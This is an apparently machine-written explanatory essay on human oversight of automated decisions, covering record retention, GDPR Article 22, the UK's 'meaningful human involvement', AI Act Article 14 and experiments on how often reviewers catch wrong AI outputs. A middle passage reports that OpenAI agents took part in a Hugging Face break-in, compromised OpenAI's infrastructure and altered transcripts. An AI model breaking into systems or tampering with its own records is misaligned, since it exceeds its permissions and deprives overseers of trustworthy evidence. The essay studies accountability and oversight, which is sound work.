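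Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, an organisation may keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires, and the possibility that somebody might need the data one day does not count as a purpose. The limit matters for bank statements because they reveal far more than the claimant's income, including where she shops, which doctors she pays and who sends her money.

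The conflict is smaller than it looks, because defending or examining a decision is a legitimate reason to keep data for a limited time. The GDPR's right to erasure does not apply to data that someone needs for a legal claim. A claimant who expects to appeal can also demand that the office keep data it would otherwise delete. Few people who have just lost their rent help are likely to know this, so the office should not rely on them to ask.

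A workable schedule would keep the whole file until the deadline for appeals has passed, with a margin for late ones, and then reduce it to a few fields such as the outcome, the versions and the category of each payment. An appeal would stop the deletion of that claim's file, and once the panel suspects a wider fault, the office should stop deleting the files of similar claims too. The company would have to keep each old model for at least as long as the files.

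A court can override any such schedule. When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, it wanted evidence of how ChatGPT had used its articles. On 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. OpenAI objected that the order invaded the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the case, but a district judge rejected the objection in June.

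The duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside. In November the magistrate judge ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had proposed to produce only those that a search linked to the plaintiffs' work. The district judge upheld the order for the full sample in January 2026. The plaintiffs had good reason to distrust a selection made by their opponent, but avoiding one meant preserving an enormous number of private conversations. Keeping fewer records reduces what an office can be made to hand over, but an office that keeps too few may be unable to answer a claimant.

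### Who may look, and on what terms

Keeping a record does not give the claimant access to it. The GDPR entitles her to a copy of her own data, which should include the draft about her but may not include the model's instructions. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because its third-party owner claimed intellectual property in it. They recommend that buyers make sure they can audit a supplier or compel it to provide information.

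To protect other claimants' privacy, the panel can send in an auditor to check whether the fault affected them, instead of reading thousands of bank statements itself. The auditor reads only what is necessary and reports the number of refusals in which a deposit tipped the result.

OpenAI set the terms of the review it underwent after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they took no payment and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. The review did not cover earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's investigation and planned remedies. The agents had altered some of the transcripts.

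OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published account, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. To protect themselves, the three investigators stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is useful because readers learn whether a redaction matters even though they cannot see what OpenAI removed. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response.

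METR published its own proposal for such investigations on 28 July, four weeks before the review appeared, according to its *Updates*. The table compares the access METR proposed, as summarised by The Decoder, with the access in the August review.

| Access METR asks for | August review |
| --- | --- |
| Running every model involved and reproducing the behaviour | No ability to query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity, according to Senator Josh Hawley |
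| Complete transcripts, or the environments themselves | About 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning |
| Interviews with staff | OpenAI arranged conversations with staff |
| Searching the training data for similar incidents | Earlier incidents in training were out of scope |

The number of transcripts comes from Redwood Research, which calls the arrangement an excellent precedent. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), by contrast, quotes Hawley's complaint that OpenAI had redacted many important details about the main model. He also accuses the company of letting the evaluations continue when it knew its agents were misbehaving. The August review could not settle that accusation because it did not determine when OpenAI learned of the behaviour. This is a serious omission because an accountability forum judges an actor largely by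 what it did once it knew of a problem.

Redaction remains a problem even when reviewers have more time. METR later analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks, in a study of how fast the company was developing its models. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could report its estimates. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, one of the company's founders conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up. Companies do have secrets worth protecting, but a reader cannot tell whether a redaction protects a secret or spares the company embarrassment unless an independent person has seen both the redacted and unredacted versions and can say which.

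Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work within the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first is the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture is a poor choice, however good its staff are.

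The alternative is a reviewer with legal powers. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* describes a proposal by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI for a federal agency modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes. The agency could compel documents and testimony, and companies would have to preserve evidence, as airlines must preserve wreckage. In return, investigations would begin only after defined triggers and cover only the incident, and the law would protect certain confidential information.

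Legal authority needs a means of enforcement. Members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI for its internal incident logs by 24 August and received only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). The advantage of review by consent is speed. The three investigators were inside OpenAI while its own inquiry was still under way, and they published within seven weeks of the attack. A sensible arrangement might start with a review by invitation to establish the basic facts, then follow it with one that has the power to demand whatever the company left out.

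The appeal panel is in a similar position on a small scale. It can probably order the benefit office to produce its file, but its authority may not extend to the software company, which holds the old model and knows the reason for replacing it. The office's contract with the company should therefore require the company, before any dispute arises, to keep every version of the model for as long as appeals can run, let an independent expert test those versions, and disclose known faults and when it discovered them. If the company wants to withhold anything from the panel, the expert should see it first and state whether it matters to the case.

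## What counts as human revision

When the panel reopens the cleaner's claim in October, it does work that the caseworker could have done in March. Such work counts as human revision only if the person doing it examines the system's output and has the power to act on what she finds. A caseworker who signs a draft without looking at it is therefore not revising, and neither is a trainee who studies every draft but cannot change any of them.

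Accepting a draft is also revision, as long as the person examined it first. Acceptance is hard to judge afterwards because a careful approval and a careless one can leave the same log entry.

### Six acts and their timing

An override replaces the system's output with a different decision, whereas an edit may leave the decision unchanged. Rejecting a draft leads to an override or an escalation, since someone still has to decide the claim.

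| Act | In the benefit office | When | What it can still prevent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | The caseworker checks the draft and signs it | Before the letter goes out | Further delay, if the draft is right |
| Edit | She deletes the sentence about concealing income | Before the letter goes out | A false accusation, but not the refusal |
| Override | She replaces the refusal with an award | Before the letter goes out | The whole loss |
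| Escalate | She passes the claim to her supervisor | Before the letter goes out | The whole loss, if the supervisor acts in time |
| Stop | Someone switches off the drafting model, or halts an agent partway through a claim | During a task | Any step the system has not yet taken |
| Reopen on appeal | The panel decides the claim again | After the letter goes out | Further missed payments, but not an eviction that has already happened |

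The caseworker's deletion on 10 March changed the draft but had no effect on the decision. An office that counts every changed draft as proof of human control would count this one too.

She approved the letter at 14:20 and it left at 16:05. Between those times, a supervisor could have withdrawn it without the claimant seeing a refusal. Escalating the claim would also have held the letter back, but the claimant's rent would still have come due while she waited for the supervisor.

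Stopping matters most with agents, which can do harm before they produce anything that looks like a decision. Suppose an agent emails the claimant's previous landlord about the deposit, and the caseworker stops it a minute later. She can still prevent a refusal, but the landlord already knows that his former tenant has applied for help with her rent. Switching off the drafting model for the whole office would hold up 3,000 claims a month, most of them with nothing wrong, so it is a poor response to doubts about a single letter.

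The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, uses separate terms for revision before and after a decision. In its draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), "human involvement" means a person's part in making the decision, and "human intervention" means a review that someone requests after an automated decision. The reviewer should have all the data the system used and must also consider new evidence. The organisation has one month to respond, or up to three months if the case is complex.

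### Monitoring and limits

Revision is one part of the wider activity of human oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The people assigned to it monitor the system and intervene when something needs correcting. The paper came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from fields including computer science, psychology and law, and it divides oversight into at least three layers:

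- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before they cause harm. In the benefit office this is the caseworker's job.
- **Systemic oversight** deals with patterns across many outputs. An analyst might notice that the model misreads returned deposits and have the software company change its instructions.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual duties. The city's data protection officer might find that caseworkers are signing refusals unread and order the office to suspend the system.

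Human revision mostly happens in the real-time layer. The analyst's work improves later drafts, but it helps the cleaner only if somebody also sends her claim back for a new decision. The layers depend on one another, because a caseworker who cannot fix the model has to report the fault to someone who can. Gaube and colleagues assign the layers to roles rather than individuals, so one person can use a system, correct its output and report a pattern.

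Aggregate monitoring can miss an error that is obvious in a single file. Suppose the office normally refuses 20% of its 3,000 monthly claims, or 600. Chance alone would typically move that number by about 22, and in most months it would fall between 556 and 644. If the model wrongly refuses 30 people because of returned deposits, the total rises to 630, which is within the normal range. A caseworker who reads the cleaner's bank statement can see the problem in a minute. But if the model were slightly harsher towards one group of claimants, each refusal might look reasonable, and only a comparison of thousands of decisions would reveal the difference.

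Limits set in advance work without anyone's attention when a claim is processed. The office could, for example, stop the model from drafting a decision whenever a statement shows a single payment above 1,000 euros. That limit would have caught the cleaner's deposit, but only if someone had thought of one-off payments beforehand. Setting it would not count as revising her claim. The ICO likewise says in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), another chapter of its draft guidance, that designing or building a system is not meaningful human involvement, because it happens long before anyone makes a decision about a particular person.

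A limit can still give a person a chance to revise what an agent does, though. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO lists human approval of high-risk actions among the emerging ways to control agents, alongside restricted access and limits on tools. If the office's agent needed approval before emailing a landlord, the system would pause it automatically, but a person would still have to read the email.

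### Four conditions for effective revision

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power (she can change the outcome), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation), self-control (she is in charge of her own actions) and fitting intentions (she wants to do the job properly). The claim is easiest to test on caseworkers who each lack only one of these and who all receive the draft that counts the cleaner's deposit as income.

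**The reviewer cannot change the outcome.** The caseworker spots the deposit and wants to correct the figure, but the software lets her change only the wording. A comment box sends her objection to a mailbox that nobody reads. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option and give the example of a broken stop button. They distinguish it from an option that is real but unattractive. If rejecting the draft sent the claim to the back of a six-week queue, the caseworker would still have causal power, but the office would have given her a strong reason not to use it.

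This caseworker can change anything, but she lacks access to the relevant facts. Her screen shows only the draft and the average of 1,550 euros, so she can check that 1,550 is more than 1,400 but cannot find out that 1,200 euros of the income was a deposit. Sterz and colleagues do not require complete knowledge, and if she had the bank statements, she could manage without understanding how the model works.

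A caseworker **lacks self-control** when she recognises the deposit in the statements and means to correct the figure, but has signed 60 drafts since lunch on very little sleep and signs this one out of habit before correcting it. More often, a tired person's attention wanders and she never notices the deposit, so she also loses access to the facts. Sterz and colleagues accept that the conditions overlap in this way. They blame the job as much as the person, since an ordinary person cannot stay alert if the work is dull enough.

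The last caseworker lacks **fitting intentions**. She sees the deposit, could correct it in five minutes and is wide awake, but she signs because her team has a target for claims closed per day. Sterz and colleagues warn of a similar conflict in recruitment, when a manager has to find the best candidates and also watch for unfairness in the ranking. This complicates Gaube and colleagues' idea that one person can fill several roles, because the caseworker has to clear the queue but is also supposed to slow it down. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the design of overseers' jobs. It concedes that designers may be unable to prevent poor oversight by people with bad intentions, but suggests that more motivating work could make good intentions more likely.

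The cleaner gets the same letter in all four variants, but each variant calls for a different remedy. Training would not help the caseworker whose software is locked, and unlocking the software would not help the one trying to meet a target.

The definition is less useful for deciding whether a particular review was good enough. Sterz and colleagues say that a person has enough knowledge when she knows enough to achieve her relevant objectives. If a caseworker misses an error, someone can always conclude afterwards that she didn't know enough. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness by pointing out that a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. But the benefit office still has to decide how much knowledge is enough for rent claims.

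### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

European law has restricted decisions made by machines alone for much longer than it has regulated AI. A French law of 1978 barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that involve assessing someone's behaviour. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces Article 22 of the GDPR back to that law. Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have a legal effect on a person, such as the refusal of a social benefit, or affect her in a similarly significant way.

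Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A benefit office would normally have to rely on such a law. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The cleaner's refusal falls outside Article 22 if a human took part in it, so the dispute would be about what counts as taking part. In 2017 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that the involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". The decision therefore still falls under Article 22 if a caseworker simply approves whatever the model drafts.

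Regulators have an easier task when no human took part in the decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about 825 million euros, partly for breaching Article 22. Uber's systems had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings without human involvement, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026). Uber disputes the fine and says it ended these practices in 2021 and 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026).

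The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a harder case, SCHUFA (C-634/21), on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores for banks and other businesses. It could argue that it had decided nothing, because the bank decided whether to grant the loan. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could have avoided Article 22 by leaving the final step to someone else.

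The judgment concerned two organisations, whereas the benefit office runs the model and signs the letter itself. But if a number from a credit agency can count as a decision, it would be odd to exclude the model's fully written refusal. A court that followed this reasoning would look at how heavily the caseworker relied on the draft and would not treat her signature as conclusive.

### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

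The United Kingdom put meaningful human involvement into statute with the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The government can specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful.

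The consequences are milder than in the EU. Since 5 February 2026, an organisation may generally make significant decisions automatically, as long as it tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions apply to sensitive data such as health information.

The ICO's draft guidance fills in what "meaningful" requires. The person should:

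- assess the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

These criteria apply to each decision about a person. If the office checked one refusal in ten, the other nine would still be solely automated. Human involvement must also come before the decision takes effect, so if the March approval was a rubber stamp, the October appeal cannot make up for it. The ICO says organisations should also record how the reviewer was involved.

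The criteria overlap with the first two conditions from Sterz and colleagues, power and knowledge. They do not explicitly address exhaustion or a caseworker who puts her target first. They are also not final. The ICO consulted on the draft until 29 May 2026 and still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report dated 13 November.

The same Act sets a lower bar for the intelligence services. The equivalent label does not apply to their decisions if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A "reject" button would apparently be enough, even if nobody used it. The wording for everyone else requires a person to have been involved, which is better for the claimant but harder to prove.

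### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 concerns the design of the system. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It will apply to systems that assess benefit claims from December 2027, on the same day as the logging duties. As appropriate to the circumstances, the person overseeing the system must be able to:

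- understand its capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence speaks against it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or bring it to a safe halt.

Article 26(2) separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together these provisions would rule out the caseworker with the locked software, but they might not help the one who cannot see the bank statements. Sterz and colleagues point out that the list in Article 14 covers understanding the system's output but does not mention its input, where someone has to look to recognise a returned deposit. They also find little in the article that corresponds to fitting intentions, though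 they think the Act's penalties give people a reason to comply.

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. They can therefore exclude some of the uses where a false match would do the most damage.

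It matters a great deal that the two people check separately. Suppose each lets one false match in five through. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 25. If the second checker sees the first one's approval and trusts it, or if the same lookalikes fool them both, the pair may do hardly better than one person. Gaube and colleagues found a related problem when they tried their framework on a hiring system. By writing down the roles, they saw that two designated overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other.

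### The caseworker who never disagrees

A caseworker who spends eight minutes on every file and has never changed a decision might be checking each claim and finding that the model is right. She might also be reading the file with the model's draft already in mind and noticing whatever fits it. Sterz and colleagues describe this as anchoring, in which people who have seen a system's answer pay more attention to the evidence that agrees with it.

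A reviewer's record of approving every draft without a correction proves little until it is long. If 1% of drafts are wrong, the chance that 100 in a row are all correct is about 37%, so even a perfect reviewer could approve 100 without a correction. The chance that 1,000 in a row are all correct is about 1 in 23,000, so a reviewer who has approved that many without a correction has almost certainly missed some errors. The office can draw this conclusion only if it knows the error rate from a source other than her own reviews.

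Even that would not show that she deferred to the model. She may have worked out every claimant's income herself and wrongly counted a returned deposit, as the model apparently did. She deferred only if a different draft would have changed her decision. To find out, the office would have to give her the same kind of file with opposite drafts, one refusing the help and one granting it. If she signed both, she was deferring to the model.

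None of the legal tests requires this experiment. Article 22 rightly excludes a token review, but an office has to judge from the outside whether the caseworker's eight minutes were token. The "draws strongly" test is no better if a court infers reliance on the draft from how often the decision follows it, because that measure would count both the deferential caseworker and a careful colleague whose model happens to be accurate as relying on it. A provider can satisfy Article 14 by building a system that lets the caseworker disagree, even if she never does.

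The UK guidance comes closest because it concerns what the person did in each case, though it still allows that person to agree with the system. In one of the ICO's examples, an attendance system flags a worker as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement even though the manager did what the system prompted. An earlier ICO post put more weight on proof. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), decisions may effectively count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output. That seems the better rule, since the office controls the evidence and the claimant has none. But a typed sentence can be enough to demonstrate review, and a caseworker who defers to the system can type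 "income checked" without checking it.

A claimant's rights should therefore not depend on which kind of caseworker she gets. The ICO sensibly advises an organisation to apply the safeguards to everyone if it cannot reliably tell which people a decision will affect significantly. The benefit office could do the same when human involvement is in doubt, by telling every claimant that a model drafted the letter and letting anyone it refuses ask for a new decision from a caseworker who has not seen the draft.

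## How often reviewers catch wrong outputs

Experimenters measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting outputs they know to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers correct, which gives the catch rate. A complete test also measures the false-correction rate, the share of right outputs that reviewers change to wrong ones, because a caseworker who overturned every refusal would have a perfect catch rate for wrong refusals while also reversing the right ones.

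### One dangerous command in a session

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. Until August 2026, it normally asked for permission first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how people respond to these requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command.

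Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Habit is the obvious explanation, but the announcement does not state whether the dangerous commands appeared at random times. If they did not, the testers who clicked fastest would have been the most likely to reach 50 requests, and differences between testers would explain part of the drop.

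Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing human approval with its own automatic check, so it benefits if people appear to catch few dangerous commands. It also gives no false-correction rate for the testers. The testers worked in a test environment where a bad command could not have destroyed anything they cared about, and developers with their own files at risk might check more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Even if real developers caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would still approve about six in ten.

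### Doctors and wrong advice

The best-known earlier experiment concerned breast X-rays. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a standard category of suspicion for cancer. With each image the radiologists saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the product's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

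| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is effectively a catch rate. More experienced reviewers caught a good deal more of the wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced group missed more than half.

The gap between the columns overstates the harm, because right advice improves accuracy as well as wrong advice lowering it. A simulation with 223 health professionals compared both with a baseline, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. Wrong advice still pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline, while right advice made a correct decision ten times as likely. (That presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.)

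Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, so the catch rate was between 25% and 35%. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe.

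The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. They failed to correct the error in 65% to 75% of the drafts, so they must have edited roughly three in ten but missed it, as the caseworker did in March.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York City and found that they used 19.4% of the replies AI had drafted for them. This low rate is weak evidence that they were catching errors, because the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response at all. The professionals may have ignored a draft because it was faulty or because they did not need it.

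Review by clinicians works in some settings. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians checking such a note know what happened in the consultation, so a wrong drug name stands out. Omissions may be harder to spot, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. Editing also takes time, with clinicians in simulations needing an average of 4.5 minutes per draft.

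In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, less experienced physicians diagnosed more accurately when they saw a language model's suggestions, while specialists did not improve. Biased suggestions removed much of the gain. Together with the mammography results, this suggests that an office's newest caseworkers benefit most from a good model and are most easily misled by a bad one.

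### Professionals who did not follow the advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether people would stop an AI system from discriminating. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. They did the fieldwork in summer 2023, and the Commission released the full report in January 2025.

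In the first stage of the experiment, 528 members of the public played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, then decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers trained AI models to predict the results from each applicant's age, education, income and score on a questionnaire that stood in for an interview. A second, "generic" version also used gender and nationality. It favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. Each professional then made 12 choices between two applicants, and earned more if a person they had picked did well. One group of 460 decided alone, 474 saw advice from the first, fair version, and 477 saw advice from the generic one. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the advice could lead them to discriminate.

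Few of the professionals relied heavily on either version. When the system graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the better-rated one only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. The advice still affected their choices. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women, while those given the fair version showed no such preference and those given the generic version discriminated against women. The warning made no visible difference, since people followed the discriminatory version as readily as the fair one.

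Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. That is right on average, but a small, consistent influence over thousands of choices can change who gets hired even when most people ignore it. Gaudeul and colleagues also write that the professionals overrode the fair version of the AI to suit their own preferences. Their regressions support only a weaker claim, because personal preferences affected choices about as much with either version as with no AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

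Green and Chen found something similar in 2019 with 554 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The participants predicted how likely criminal defendants were to get into trouble if a court released them before trial. Even when they saw a risk tool's prediction, they were less accurate than the tool alone, and seeing the prediction led them to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. The Joint Research Centre's experiment weakens the objection that online workers have no expertise and little reason to try, because professionals whose pay depended on the result did no better with the AI's help than without it.

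Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find bias in such experts reported much weaker effects than the rest. In the public sector, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) compared advice from an algorithm with identical advice from a human expert in three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow the algorithm more readily than the human expert. This is reassuring about algorithms specifically, but a caseworker who defers to all confident advice will still approve wrong drafts.

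Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people alone outperformed the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. In the second case, reviewers must have done more harm by changing correct outputs than good by fixing wrong ones.

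Gaube and colleagues would call this a test of synergy, the most demanding of three standards for oversight. The other two are that a person can take over when the system fails and that she detects its errors. A reviewer could fail the test of synergy and still stop some serious mistakes. The experiments in the meta-analysis date from before mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about long drafts or agents. The newer tests with planted errors fill part of that gap. They also measure the catch rate directly, whereas a combined accuracy score mixes it with everything else that affects accuracy.

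### Offices where almost nobody disagrees

In working systems, researchers usually know only how often people overrode the output. This override rate is often tiny.

Spain's police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will suffer further violence. Officers can raise the risk level it assigns. According to a 2022 audit by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, officers kept the system's level in about 95% of cases.

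Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change a profile but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Polish researchers attributed this to lack of time, fear of having to justify a change to a supervisor, and a belief that the computer was objective. Only the last is automation bias, because a clerk who was short of time or afraid of a supervisor may have known that the profile was wrong.

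The health insurer Cigna is a more extreme case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that over two months the company's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests that software had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the reporting and said that the process speeds up payment for routine procedures. Some of the refusals may well have been correct, but no one can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so times this short can show that a review did not take place.

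### What an override rate can mean

Even override rates as low as the Spanish and Polish ones may only mean that the system is accurate, and the same is true of one caseworker's unbroken run of approvals. Suppose three benefit offices each process 3,000 claims a month and override 60 drafts, a rate of 2%.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong drafts | 60 | 300 | 60 |
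| Wrong drafts corrected | 57 | 57 | 6 |
| Catch rate | 95% | 19% | 10% |
| Right drafts changed to wrong ones | 3 | 3 | 54 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions sent out | 6 | 246 | 108 |

Office A has an accurate model and excellent caseworkers. Office B has a poor model, and its caseworkers miss four errors in five. Office C has a model as good as Office A's, but its caseworkers add more errors than they correct, so the office sends out 108 wrong decisions instead of the 60 it would send out without them. All three offices have the same override rate, so a manager who saw only that rate would think they were the same. Telling caseworkers to override more would not help either, since they could meet a 5% target by changing drafts at random.

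An approval rate doesn't show how often reviewers catch dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, and takes this as a sign that many click without reading. It also concedes that most requests probably concern safe, routine commands. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Claude Code users reject about 30 in 1,000, but they could still be approving the dangerous one.

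The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work, so they are willing to refuse its proposals. Attention may explain part of the contrast, because users see a plan once but may see a hundred permission requests a day. But users also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, whereas few developers have a preference about a command that lists the files in a folder. The two percentages therefore do not show that users review plans better. The planted command is much stronger evidence, although the people tested were paid testers and not these users.

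Approval rates also exclude actions that users were never asked to approve. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval requests, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. If the most impatient users turn review off, the approval rate covers only the more patient users who remain.

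An experienced colleague could tell the offices apart by deciding a random sample of the accepted claims again, using the original documents and without seeing the draft. In a sample of 300, she would expect to find about 25 wrong decisions in Office B, 5 or 6 in Office C and probably none in Office A. She should also check the 60 overrides. In Office C, she would find that the model had been right in 54 of them.

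Planting errors is a faster way to measure how often reviewers catch them, and it also works when real errors are too rare for a sample to contain many. A third approach is to compare override rates before and after the system changes. If the software company releases a version that makes three times as many mistakes and the override rate stays at 2%, the caseworkers are probably not responding to the mistakes. This comparison needs an independent count of the errors too.

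All of these methods assume that there is a right answer. Rent help has one, because the bank statements and the income rules determine the amount. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that in hiring, the provider and the person overseeing the system may have different ideas of fairness, and without an agreed correct result it is hard to show that the machine swayed anyone. The paper concludes that expert testimony is for now the only viable way to prove automation bias. Predictions of violence are also hard to check. If the police protect a woman whom VioGén rates as high-risk and nothing happens to her, the rating may have been wrong, or the protection may have worked.

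### Screeners who noticed a faulty score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is one of the few places where researchers could later identify errors made by a working system. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a county screener sees a risk score generated by software and decides whether to investigate. For a time, a fault made the software miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners saw wrong scores, and nobody told them. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

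The screeners were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, even for high scores, where they needed a supervisor's approval to disregard the recommendation. They never saw the correct score, so they must have relied on other information. They had the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves.

This is good evidence that people can catch a machine's errors in ordinary work. It does not give a catch rate comparable with Anthropic's, because it shows a tendency across many calls and some screeners followed faulty scores. The analysis was possible only because the county had kept both the scores screeners saw and the data needed to correct them.

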